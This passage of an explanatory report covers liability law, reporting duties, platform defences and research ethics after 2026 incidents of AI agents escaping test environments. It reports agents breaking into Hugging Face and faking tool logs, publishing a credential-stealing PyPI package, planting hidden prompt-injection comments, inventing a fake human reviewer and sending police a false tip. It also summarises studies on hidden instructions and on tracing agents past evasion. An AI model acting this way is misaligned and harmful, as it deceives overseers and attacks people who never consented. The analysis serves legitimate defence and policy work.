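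Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) makes a similar point about intent, and suggests that the act may not cover someone who negligently or recklessly releases a system that can cause real harm. Section 3 does cover recklessness about impairing a computer, but only if the person knows that the conduct causing the impairment is unauthorised. A section 3 charge would therefore fail against most testers for much the same reason as a charge under the American offence.

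Staff who see an agent attacking a stranger during a run and let it continue would find it much harder to deny knowledge or intent. The testers' accounts of 2026 describe no such case, although OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission in May.

### Negligence and financial losses

Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that legal experts expect most civil suits over AI agents to depend on negligence. A victim does not have to prove intent, but must show that the tester owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates.

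Whether a tester owes a duty depends partly on whether it could have foreseen harm to someone like the victim. Before July 2026, a tester could argue that it had no reason to expect an agent to attack strangers. That argument weakened with each disclosure. AISI began its test on 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly described the attack on Hugging Face, so AISI would find the argument harder to make than Google, whose incident was in May.

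For the second element, American courts sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant should have taken a precaution if its cost, *B*, was less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. If each organisation in Anthropic's first review lost $50,000, the invented figure used earlier to price a compensation fund, *P* × *L* would be about $1 a run.

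An automatic check that a network is closed should cost much less than that. Paying someone $60 an hour to watch a ten-hour run would cost $600. That would not be justified under the formula even if the total loss had been $10 million, which works out to about $71 a run. On these figures, a tester was negligent if it skipped the automatic check, but not for failing to have a person watch every run. The calculation uses a probability that nobody knew beforehand, so a court would have to ask what the tester should have estimated at the time.

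Testers might also dispute causation by pointing to the agent's unexpected choices or the victim's poor security. The first argument is weak because the precautions exist to guard against unexpected choices, but the second may reduce the damages. Victims will also have trouble getting evidence. Lowenstein Sandler observes that the organisations that caused the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents held the main records of what happened.

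The type of loss may be the largest obstacle to a negligence claim. Courts in both the United States and England are generally reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury to a person or damage to property. Most costs of a break-in, such as staff hours, outside investigators and lost business, are purely economic. Deleted records might count as damaged property, but courts have not treated data consistently. Victims who cannot prove intent, which the CFAA requires and negligence does not, may therefore be unable to recover losses that the CFAA might otherwise cover.

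### A government tester

AISI is part of a UK government department, but that would not by itself protect it from a civil claim in England. Under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, people can sue the government for its employees' negligence much as they could sue a private employer. Prosecuting AISI would be harder because statutes generally don't bind the Crown unless Parliament made them do so. Individual officials, however, have no general immunity from prosecution.

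Demir, the student who exposed the attack on myNetwork, lives in the United States, where foreign governments are broadly immune from lawsuits, except over some wrongful acts that cause injury or property damage in the country. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a federal appeals court refused to apply this exception to spyware that a foreign government had allegedly sent from abroad, because part of the alleged wrong had taken place outside the United States. AISI's agents also worked from abroad, so a similar claim against AISI would probably fail.

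Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities on the day it stopped the test. The centre gives advice and helps organisations respond to attacks, but does not prosecute anyone.

### The security company breached through PyPI

Together, these rules might allow the security company whose scanner installed Claude Mythos 5's package to claim against both Anthropic, which trained the model and commissioned the test, and Irregular, which provided the environment.

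The company would have a good initial case under the CFAA. Although the scanner installed the package voluntarily, the company never authorized anyone to use the stolen credentials to enter its database. The cost of investigating and replacing credentials could easily exceed the law's $5,000 loss threshold.

The claim would probably fail on intent. No one at Anthropic or Irregular knew that the model would upload the package, and the model had no information that the company existed when it did so. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, which is good evidence that nobody meant it to enter an outside system.

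The model at first considered that the upload might be a real attack, so the company might ask a court to treat the model's reasoning as the developer's own. There is no precedent for this, and it might not be enough to show that the developer knew. American law can treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but only if a person believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. When questioned, the model estimated a 5 percent chance that its target was real, then lowered the estimate.

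The company has a better chance with a negligence claim. The strongest evidence is the instruction in the scenario's setup document for developers to install a package that did not exist on PyPI. Whoever wrote the document could have foreseen that an agent trying to gain access would register the name. If the connection was open, the package would reach real scanners. Irregular was also responsible for the environment, which was not properly isolated.

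Anthropic also had failures of its own. It ran the model without classifiers, had no monitoring that would stop the run, and did not discover the break-in until it reviewed old transcripts. It could argue that it reasonably relied on a specialist contractor. A court could hold both companies responsible, and their contract might then determine how they divide the cost.

Causation looks fairly straightforward because Anthropic's transcript records each step. The defendants could try to reduce the damages by arguing that a scanner built to run hostile code should not have held working credentials. The main uncertainty is the loss. If the company can show only money spent on investigation and repair, a court might reject the claim even if it finds that both defendants were careless.

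### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a person or company must pay for harm it causes even if it was careful and meant no harm. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) compares it with the rule in many places for owners of dangerous animals such as tigers. The security company would then not have to prove intent or carelessness, although a statute would still have to cover financial losses.

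Supporters point to gaps in current law. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that if an agent does something that would be criminal for a person, current law might hold nobody responsible (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). This worry is reasonable for criminal law but too pessimistic for civil cases in which a victim can show negligence. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, although he also thinks state negligence law and other existing rules could hold them to account (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

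In a commentary on an earlier California bill, the Institute for Law & AI argues that strict liability would make developers ask what would make their systems safe, rather than which formal requirements they must meet to avoid losing in court. It considers the effect on innovation the strongest objection, but replies that developers would pay only for harm they cause, so a system that creates more value than harm should still be worth building.

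Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks want AI companies to be liable, but think existing liability laws would work better than new rules, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Bessent told Congress that creators should be liable for "what they build and generate". This sounds like strict liability, but the existing laws he prefers often require proof of intent or carelessness. By contrast, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in 2025 would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published information about their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025).

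Kahn also objects that strict liability might not work, might discourage open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. It could fail, for example, if a disaster cost more than the developer could pay. Open-source developers would have particular reason to worry, since they can't control what others do with a model they release.

These objections are much weaker for tests than for AI products in general. Known losses from tests are small compared with the developers' revenue, and a tester controls the model, the task and the network. Victims gain nothing directly from the test and have no chance to refuse it. Strict liability would therefore be easier to justify for whoever runs a live test than for everything a released model does.

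Strict liability could, however, discourage testers from looking for past incidents, because they would expect to pay for any they found. The victims Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the break-ins, so Anthropic exposed itself to claims by searching its own transcripts. Strict liability would work better if testers also had to keep and review transcripts and were penalized for telling victims late.

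### The SAFE AI Act and other proposals

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Covering unintended actions would address the main weakness of a CFAA claim. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the act as the strongest of three serious federal bills on advanced AI. The act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous models.

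As of 4 December, the act was a discussion draft by two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to seek passage in the next one.

The sponsors first published an outline on 19 November. In the statement *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems." According to the statement, the legislation will include incident reporting and civil penalties. Such penalties normally go to the government, so the separate rule on liability would matter more to victims.

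Other proposals would treat the PyPI case differently:

| Proposal | Basis for liability | Likely effect in the PyPI case |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | A model's unintended action against a third party | Anthropic could be liable; Irregular's position is unclear |
| CLAIM Act | Harm caused by an agent, even if the developer took reasonable care | Anthropic could be liable |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Reckless design by developers or reckless deployment by users | Either company could be liable, but only if reckless |
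| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Catastrophic harm, without proof of negligence | Neither would be liable, because the harm was too small |

Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would still require fault. Roll Call reported that Hawley had announced plans for the bill on 29 September, and two days later Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, described it as introduced. Stanciuc writes that the bill would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Courts would then have to decide what limits are reasonable in a test meant to measure those skills.

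The Future of Life Institute wrote its *Strict Liability Model Bill* (2026) for US states to adopt. According to the institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026), victims would have six years to sue after discovering the injury, and developers could not use contracts to make others cover their costs. Both rules would also be useful for smaller incidents, since victims may not notice a break-in for months and developers often rely on contractors.

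### Duties to report an incident

Three laws require developers to report certain AI incidents to public authorities, but they mostly concern much greater harm than the known tests caused.

| Law | Report to | Deadline | Duty to tell the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | State regulator | 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No |

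SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers deaths and injuries caused by loss of control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. None of the known test incidents approached those thresholds. The law also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and the test was not designed to provoke it.

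The Hugging Face attack might meet that last definition, because OpenAI's agents faked records of their tool use and tried to alter logs. The PyPI case probably doesn't, since Anthropic found no attempt by the model to hide evidence.

New York's law largely follows California's definitions but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of the 2026 incidents described here.

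The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which include serious harm to people or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. A large theft of personal data might qualify, but the theft of a few credentials probably would not. A voluntary EU code of practice also asks developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. The Act excludes much of the testing done before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover a break-in by an unreleased research model.

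These duties fall on developers, so a contractor such as Irregular or a government tester such as AISI would not have to report anything under them. Data-breach laws often require notice to affected people, but generally from the organisation that holds the data. If a test agent breaks into a company, that company may therefore have to notify its own customers, which it can't do until it knows about the break-in.

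The closest thing to a general duty towards victims is a White House demand from 9 October. It followed Anthropic's disclosure that an internal agent had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Kahn, the police treated the tip as spam and the visa forms were too incomplete to process, but Anthropic told the governments involved only months later. The White House's AI task force then said that companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm, Eastland reports. Remedying harm would usually require telling the victim what happened, but the task force did not specify a penalty for companies that fail to comply.

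### Investigations and lawsuits

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the inquiry began in the summer and that the agency confirmed its demands for information in October. The demands, sent on 14 October, ran to more than 50 pages for each company and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. People at other AI companies received similar demands.

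These steps gather evidence and don't mean that the FTC has found a violation. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and its request for marketing material suggests that it may compare what the companies told customers about safety with what happened. That could lead to better safeguards, but the organisations that agents broke into may not have been customers. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling also reduced the FTC's power to obtain money for people who have suffered losses.

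Hugging Face went to law enforcement when it detected the attack, as Above the Law notes. It is unclear whether this led to a criminal investigation of OpenAI or whether any victim of a test has sued. A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands, but their case concerns what the company told users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

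## How platforms and maintainers defend themselves

Most legal remedies come after an agent has done harm. Code hosts, package registries and open-source projects can sometimes stop the agent earlier, because it usually needs an account and may have to get past a scanner or persuade a human reviewer. No single defence was reliable in 2026, but several slowed agents down or limited the damage.

### Account creation

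GitHub's terms of service have long required a human to create each account. They allow "machine accounts" for automated work if the person who sets one up accepts the terms for it and takes responsibility for what it does. An agent that registers its own accounts breaks these terms, even if it behaves well afterwards.

To enforce such a rule, a platform must recognise bots. Many websites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software. WorkOS's *An agent invented a reviewer to get its pull request merged* (2026), which draws on AISI's technical report, describes mixed results. An agent failed GitHub's puzzle on one attempt but registered on another. GPT-5.6 Sol solved sign-up puzzles four times. PyPI's puzzle stopped an agent, but the agent tried it only once. WorkOS concludes that CAPTCHAs no longer stop this kind of abuse. WorkOS sells an alternative to CAPTCHAs,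 but these results support its view.

Sign-up checks slowed Claude Mythos 5 when it tried to publish its package. PyPI required an email address. According to Anthropic, the model needed a phone number to get one and failed to raise the money to buy a number. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The delay would have given a person watching the run plenty of time to intervene.

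Blocking email providers also affects honest users. PyPI's *Prohibiting Outlook email domains* (2024) announced that new accounts could no longer use Outlook or Hotmail addresses because bots were registering in bulk. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) extended the ban to inbox.ru. The first warning in that case came from a user whose AI model had recommended a nonexistent package.

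PyPI lifted the Outlook ban after August 2026, when it improved its checks on the reputation of individual addresses and began rejecting those it identified as disposable. By then, people with only an Outlook address had been unable to register for more than two years. The new check is much fairer to them, but it is unclear whether it would have rejected the address Mythos 5 used.

### Limits on new contributors

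Many projects run automatic checks on each pull request, which can mean running a stranger's code on the project's machines. If the sender has not contributed before, GitHub can hold these checks until a maintainer approves them. According to WorkOS, this hold kept the checks on the myNetwork pull request from running.

The hold protected only those machines. Demir, the student who exposed the attack, still had to run the code himself, in a container he had set up. A hold on strangers also doesn't help when an agent has stolen an insider's credentials. OpenAI's agents, for example, opened a draft pull request in one of Hugging Face's private repositories, and the automatic checks ran.

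A platform could also restrict new accounts. That might have stopped the accounts AISI's agents had just opened, but it would miss many other attackers. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) identified 43 attacks on GitHub that used instructions hidden from human readers. In the 35 cases where the attacker's account still existed, the median account age at the time of the attack was 2.8 years, and only two accounts were less than a month old.

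Platforms also can't tell from an account's age who is using it now. AISI's agents took over an account left by an earlier run, and OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face users' leaked credentials. An honest newcomer, by contrast, has no older account to use.

### Scanning and quarantine on PyPI

PyPI would struggle to review every package before publication. PyPI's *Incident Report: LiteLLM/Telnyx supply-chain attacks* (2026) reports 700 to 800 new projects a day. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook, an online guide, gives a total of 130,000 for 2025, or about 360 a day. PyPI has one full-time safety employee, who works with volunteer administrators and outside reporters. In 2025, PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports and closed 66 percent within four hours and 92 percent within a day, which means at least 160 took longer than a day.

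PyPI administrators' main response to malware used to be deleting the project, which was very hard to undo. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes a less drastic option. A quarantined project stays on the site, but ordinary installation commands cannot find it and its owner cannot change it. An administrator can later restore or delete it. PyPI also publishes the quarantine status in a machine-readable form so that installers can warn users.

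PyPI administrators can act before they are certain because quarantine is reversible. They quarantined about 140 projects between August and December 2024 and cleared only one, whose owner had broken a rule against disguised code and then corrected it. Because so few quarantines were mistaken, PyPI could probably act on somewhat weaker evidence.

In the 2024 design, quarantine applied to a whole project, so one malicious release of established software would also make its older, safe versions unavailable.

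PyPI later introduced a system that can quarantine projects without waiting for an administrator and gives extra weight to reports from trusted reporters. A 2024 proposal would have required two reports, at least one from a trusted security researcher, though the current thresholds may differ. Ordinary users can report a project through a button on its page, but they must log in first, which helps prevent abuse (PyPI, *Malware Reporting Evolved*, 2024).

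This design makes it more plausible that the security expert in Vienna and PyPI's automatic systems both helped remove Mythos 5's package. PyPI relies on outsiders who examine suspicious packages, and the known victim of Mythos 5's code was a company that does this work.

PyPI measured its response to an unrelated attack in March 2026, in which criminals published malicious versions of two established packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx.

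| Package | Upload to first report | First report to quarantine | Total exposure | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min | More than 119,000 downloads |
| Telnyx | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min | No figure published |
| Mythos 5's package | Unknown | Unknown | Less than an hour | 15 systems |

Mythos 5's package was online for the shortest time, but its obscurity protected people more than its fast removal did. People downloaded the malicious LiteLLM versions about 780 times a minute. At that rate, a package online for an hour would get about 47,000 downloads.

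PyPI quarantined the Telnyx package automatically, but the time from first report to quarantine was 45 minutes longer than for LiteLLM, which 13 users had reported. Two cases are too few for a general comparison. Still, a system that waits for several reports can't act until they arrive, and an obscure package may get only one.

### Changes since July 2026

Users can reduce their risk by not installing very new releases. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore packages published within the last few days. SecurityWeek's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Boost Supply Chain Security* reports that GitHub's update service, Dependabot, now waits at least three days before proposing a new release. Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security* (2026) adds that security updates are exempt, and quotes GitHub's explanation that three days takes users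 "past the window where most of these attacks live".

Waiting three days to install new packages would have protected an ordinary developer from Mythos 5's package, which was gone within an hour. Security companies' scanners can't use this defense, because malware would stay undetected for longer if they waited too.

Since July 2026, PyPI has also rejected new files for any release more than 14 days old, so an attacker with stolen credentials can no longer add malware to a version that people have trusted for years. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) says that nobody was known to have used this method. The rule seems to affect few honest projects, since only 56 of 15,000 leading packages had added a file for the newest version of Python more than two weeks after a release.

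The LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks prompted PyPI to return to this idea, which it had first discussed in 2024. AI played some part in the debate. One participant in the forum thread *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* worried about a "new age of autonomous and chain-able exploitation". But the rule would not have affected Mythos 5, because it published a new package.

PyPI now rejects more malformed files, because two programs can read the same malformed file differently. Such measures don't require a platform to know whether an attacker is a person or an AI agent, which is very useful when agents pose as people. Most of Hugging Face's known changes repaired the systems that OpenAI's agents had broken into.

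### Text on GitHub that only AI agents read

AISI's agent hid instructions for coding assistants in an issue on myPhotos, a second project by myNetwork's maintainer. To measure how common such hidden instructions are, Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments, including every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026. They looked for HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't show on the page but an agent usually receives with the rest of the text.

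About 4.9 million items contained hidden text, nearly all of it harmless, such as notes in a form. The researchers used two language models to narrow these to 13,141. They then removed text that came from projects' own templates and checked the remaining 5,251 items by hand, confirming 2,281 cases of text written for AI agents.

| Use | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | One agent claims a task so that others skip it |
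| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | A request for code reviews in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | A request to leave one part of a form to a human |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | An instruction to reveal passwords |

Attacks were rare, at about one in 3.3 million items, but carefully targeted. More than half addressed an agent that the project used to sort issues, review code or run checks. In nine cases, the attacker named that agent's tools or output fields, so they must have studied the project.

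The true number is probably higher, because the list of 43 doesn't include the hidden instructions that AISI's agent posted on myPhotos in July. GitHub may have removed them before the researchers collected the page, or the agent may have used a different hiding method.

The study also shows that automatic detection can be unreliable. Review confirmed only 32 of the 1,019 items that the second language model labeled "attack", and the model gave 11 other real attacks a different label. A platform that deleted everything the model labeled an attack would have removed about 30 harmless items for each real attack.

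A simpler defence is for projects to strip out HTML comments. When the researchers replayed the attacks against five models, one small model carried out 19 percent of them, but no model carried out any after the researchers stripped the comments. Stripping them would also break the hidden messages that projects use to coordinate their own agents, but those messages are themselves a risk because anyone who can post a comment can forge one.

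Some projects use hidden text defensively. Of the 313 defensive cases among the newly created issues and pull requests, 56 percent were instructions to leave a human's part of the form alone, about 32 percent were requests for agents to identify themselves, and only 4 percent were traps, such as an instruction to add robot emojis to the title. An agent that follows instructions may comply, as one did in a pull request to the Fleet project that Nakibly and Babo checked, but an agent that is inventing human identities has good reason not to.

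### Human review

Human review stopped the malicious code at myNetwork, but the agent argued with the reviewers and created a fake supporter. WorkOS warns that any system that counts approvals is weak if one agent can open several accounts, and recommends checking whether a reviewer shares a device with the author.

That advice is sensible for a company that requires two people to approve a payment. It applies less directly to GitHub, where a stranger's approval does not count towards a project's required reviews, so the false reviewer at myNetwork could only influence the maintainer's opinion. A maintainer can therefore ignore praise from an unknown account while still checking any specific warning, since trusting false praise could let malware through and checking a false warning just takes some time.

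### Suspension and appeal

SC Media reports that GitHub suspended an account belonging to one of the AISI agents only after the agent had created several malicious repositories, and that the agent then appealed while posing as a human. An agent can write an appeal in good English with almost no effort, but a member of GitHub's staff may have to spend time reading it.

GitHub cannot solve this by ignoring appeals, because it also suspends honest users, who need their appeals taken seriously. Three security and intelligence researchers told Indicator, a news site, that GitHub had restricted their accounts without warning. One had been compiling a list of research tools.

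Security researchers are especially likely to look suspicious. GitHub's policies allow them to publish malware and attack code for study, but forbid using the platform to support real attacks. A tester may therefore keep a harmful program in a repository for research. This does not mean the tester may send it to an unsuspecting maintainer, who receives a harmful program whatever the purpose of the test.

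Much harmful material also stays online. When Nakibly and Babo checked the 43 hidden attacks again in November 2026, 34 were unchanged, one had new wording and eight were gone, seven of them from a single account.

### Projects' own contribution rules

Projects have also begun to set their own limits on AI contributions. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, has banned AI-generated contributions since 2024. Matplotlib's milder rule, that a human must be involved, did not stop the agent MJ Rathbun from submitting code, and a ban would not have stopped it either. But a ban lets a maintainer close a pull request without judging the code, which saves time even if some AI-written work gets through.

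Disclosure rules are easier on people who use AI carefully. In 2025, Ghostty, a terminal program, began asking contributors to say whether they had used AI. This helps maintainers decide how closely to review a contribution, but it depends on contributors being honest. Such a rule would have required AISI's agent to disclose that it was an AI, which it was spending most of its effort hiding.

In January 2026, the whiteboard software project tldraw announced that it would automatically close pull requests from outsiders. The next month, Ghostty's creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, released Vouch, a tool that lets projects refuse contributions from strangers until someone the project trusts vouches for them.

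Vouching is probably the better compromise for projects that still want new contributors, although a patient attacker can earn trust. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to xz, a widely used compression tool, for about two years before planting a backdoor that came to light in 2024. This would be harder for an agent in a test that lasts a day or two, but agents that pass accounts from one run to the next could build a reputation over time.

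The curl project ended its cash rewards in January 2026 to remove a reason for sending worthless reports. This makes sense against people hoping for easy money, but it has little effect on a test agent, which is not trying to collect the reward. It also takes income away from researchers who find real flaws.

All these rules disadvantage honest newcomers. Someone without contacts may have nobody to vouch for them, and a closed project gives them no way to prove themselves. Projects can lose out too, since a newcomer looking for somewhere to contribute noticed the attack on myNetwork. A project that closes its pull requests can still leave its discussions open to strangers, which would keep out unwanted code while still letting them report problems.

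### Tracing an agent to its owner

A maintainer who suspects that an account belongs to an agent usually cannot find out who runs it. The maintainer sees the messages, while the company hosting the model has records of the customer's account but may not know about the harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to connect the messages to the customer's account, and cites Hugging Face's trouble identifying its attacker as an example.

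The method uses a distinctive signal called a canary. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, plants the canary where the agent will read it and notes when it does. The body then asks model providers to search for the signal in their records from a short period around that time. A provider that finds a match can warn or suspend the customer, or identify them through a legal process.

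The simplest canary is a random code, such as an invented reference number. Such codes work very well when the operator isn't trying to avoid detection. The researchers recovered every code they placed in conversations and in the web responses of their hacking tasks. But some agents summarise a web page before passing it to the model, which can remove the code, and an operator who wants to hide can have all the text rewritten first.

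For those operators, the researchers use combinations of more general properties, such as the topic and tone of a conversation or the layout of a page. They secretly choose *k* properties from a larger set, and the provider reports any session with at least *m* of them. Rewriting the text tends to preserve these properties, and removing them can remove information the agent needs.

The table gives results for five chosen properties. A match required four of them for web pages and hacking tasks, and three for conversations. In the targeted attack, the operator knew the full set of possible properties but not which five were in use.

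| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewriting | Found after targeted rewriting | Unrelated sessions matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking tasks | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The method's main weakness is false matches, shown in the last column. Their expected number is the number of unrelated sessions multiplied by the false-match rate. If 10,000 sessions were active during the search, about 1,060 would match a web-page canary by chance and 150 would match a conversation canary. Stricter settings reduce this to about 20 in either case, but then the method finds only 77 to 79 percent of the sessions it should. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the result as a list of candidates for people to review.

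The results for web pages and hacking tasks may also somewhat overstate how well the detector works. Texts with canaries were longer than those without, which gave the detector more text to analyze, and the false-match rate for hacking tasks was measured on only 150 sessions.

An operator can avoid being traced this way by running a model on its own machines. The agents in the main 2026 incidents used models from large developers, so tracing might have worked if the developers kept and searched records of internal and partner tests as well as those of ordinary customers. At myNetwork, GitHub could have posted a comment containing a random code. The agent was reading and replying to the discussion, so Anthropic might have found the code in its records and recognised AISI's test during the attack.

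Privacy is the strongest objection. A provider would have to search the sessions of many people who are not under suspicion, and a canary on a public page could identify anyone whose assistant happened to read it. A government could use the same method to find out which journalist or activist had looked at a particular document. The method also gives providers a reason to keep detailed conversation records that they might otherwise delete.

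Chocron and colleagues would limit requests to authorised bodies, record each one and require a review before anyone acts on a match. The provider would run the search itself and would not show unrelated conversations to the requesting body. These safeguards help, but they depend on who counts as authorised, and the customer would not learn of the request.

The objection is much weaker for random codes than for general properties such as tone and topic. A search for a long random code should almost never match a session that had no contact with the code, whereas a search for tone and topic would put many innocent people under review. Testers with nothing to hide have no reason to remove the codes, so the less intrusive code search would be enough to trace most of their agents.

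## Consent and containment rules for testers

Tracing an agent helps only after it has reached someone who never agreed to be part of a test. Academic researchers have experimented on outsiders without their knowledge before, and one of the rules that followed is stricter about consent than any rule AI testers have adopted since July 2026.

### Earlier experiments on people who had not agreed

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota used false names to send a few small patches to maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The patches appeared to fix minor faults, but the researchers had designed them to introduce security flaws, to test whether reviewers would catch them. If a maintainer approved a patch, the researchers planned to warn that person before it could enter the code. The university's ethics board decided that this was not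 research on human subjects.

The kernel's developers disagreed. In April 2021, after another member of the group sent patches that looked suspicious, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned contributions from the whole university. Developers then rechecked more than 400 of its earlier patches, most of which were sound. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. Under the kernel project's current guidelines, anyone may study its public code and discussions, but experiments on developers require each developer's explicit agreement.

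In December 2021, researchers from Princeton and Radboud University emailed website owners to ask how they handled requests under European and Californian privacy law. The emails came from invented people and mentioned a legal deadline for replying. Some recipients feared a lawsuit and consulted lawyers. Princeton's ethics board had also decided that the study did not involve human subjects, because the questions were about websites' practices. Jonathan Mayer, who led the study, apologised, told recipients to ignore the emails, and promised to delete the replies and write a case study for teaching research ethics. The study did not lead to a rule as firm as the kernel project's.

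Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Some accounts posed as invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. An ethics committee had advised the team to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. When the moderators told members about the experiment in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers decided not to publish, and the committee promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before future experiments.

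An ethics body had looked at each of the three projects, so review alone is weak protection. In the two American cases, the boards asked whether the people were research subjects but overlooked the time they would lose and the worry the studies would cause them. The Zurich researchers say they read every comment before it went online. Having a person approve each message, the rule AI Village eventually adopted, therefore protects strangers only if that person is willing to put the strangers' interests ahead of the experiment.

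### The Menlo Report and the customs of internet scanning

The US Department of Homeland Security's 2012 Menlo Report sets out four ethical principles for research on computers and networks. Respect for persons extends to people whom a study affects through their computers or data, even if they are not its subjects. Beneficence requires researchers to weigh harms against benefits and prepare to limit any harm that occurs. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it. Respect for law and public interest includes openness about methods and accountability for the results.

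These principles cover a maintainer whom an agent tries to deceive, even if the experiment is officially about the model. Justice is the hardest principle for live tests to satisfy, because the maintainer bears a burden while the developer benefits most directly. The public also benefits from learning that a model is dangerous, but that is a reason for the public or the developer to pay for the test.

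Researchers who scan the whole internet can't ask the owners of billions of addresses for permission, so they have developed customs for scanning without it. When Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman introduced the scanning tool ZMap in 2013, they advised researchers to scan no more than necessary and spread out the traffic. They also advised them to post a public explanation of the scan's purpose on the scanning machine and honour requests to be left out. Over about a year of their own scans, such requests covered roughly 0.1 percent of public addresses.

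### Why these rules fit agents badly

An agent test resembles an internet scan because the tester doesn't choose each target. But a scanner sends every address the same request, which its operator wrote and checked beforehand. AISI did not know whom its agents would contact or what the agents would do to them. Not knowing what the agents would do is the more serious problem, because nobody can judge whether an unknown action is harmless enough to take without consent.

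Opting out doesn't help much either. A website owner who dislikes a scan can object after the first visit, with almost no harm done. An agent's first contact may be malware, and the agent may pose as an invented person and deny that any test is happening.

Labelling could still be useful. A tester could send all its agents' traffic through IP addresses whose contact phone number GitHub can look up. The tester would also have to block services such as Tor, which AISI's agent used and which would have hidden the label.

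The kernel project's rule can't apply in its original form, because AISI could not have asked a developer for consent before its agent found that developer. The tester can still obtain consent by recruiting people and organisations before the test and then restricting the agent to them. An agent test therefore relies largely on containment to ensure that the people it affects have consented, where ordinary research would use a consent form.

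Researchers sometimes have good reasons to proceed without consent. US rules for federally funded research allow an ethics board to waive consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the research could not practicably be done without the waiver. These rules did not bind AISI, but its July test would have failed both conditions. Sending malware to strangers is more than a minimal risk. The test also did not need real open-source projects, since AISI's later test of GPT-6 Astra produced similar behaviour with simulated ones.

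### Cathedral and the limits of a bug bounty

Consent seems simplest when a company runs a bug bounty, which invites people to attack its systems and rewards those who report flaws. In October 2026, Anthropic had a dispute with Cathedral, a security startup, over what Anthropic's bounty allowed.

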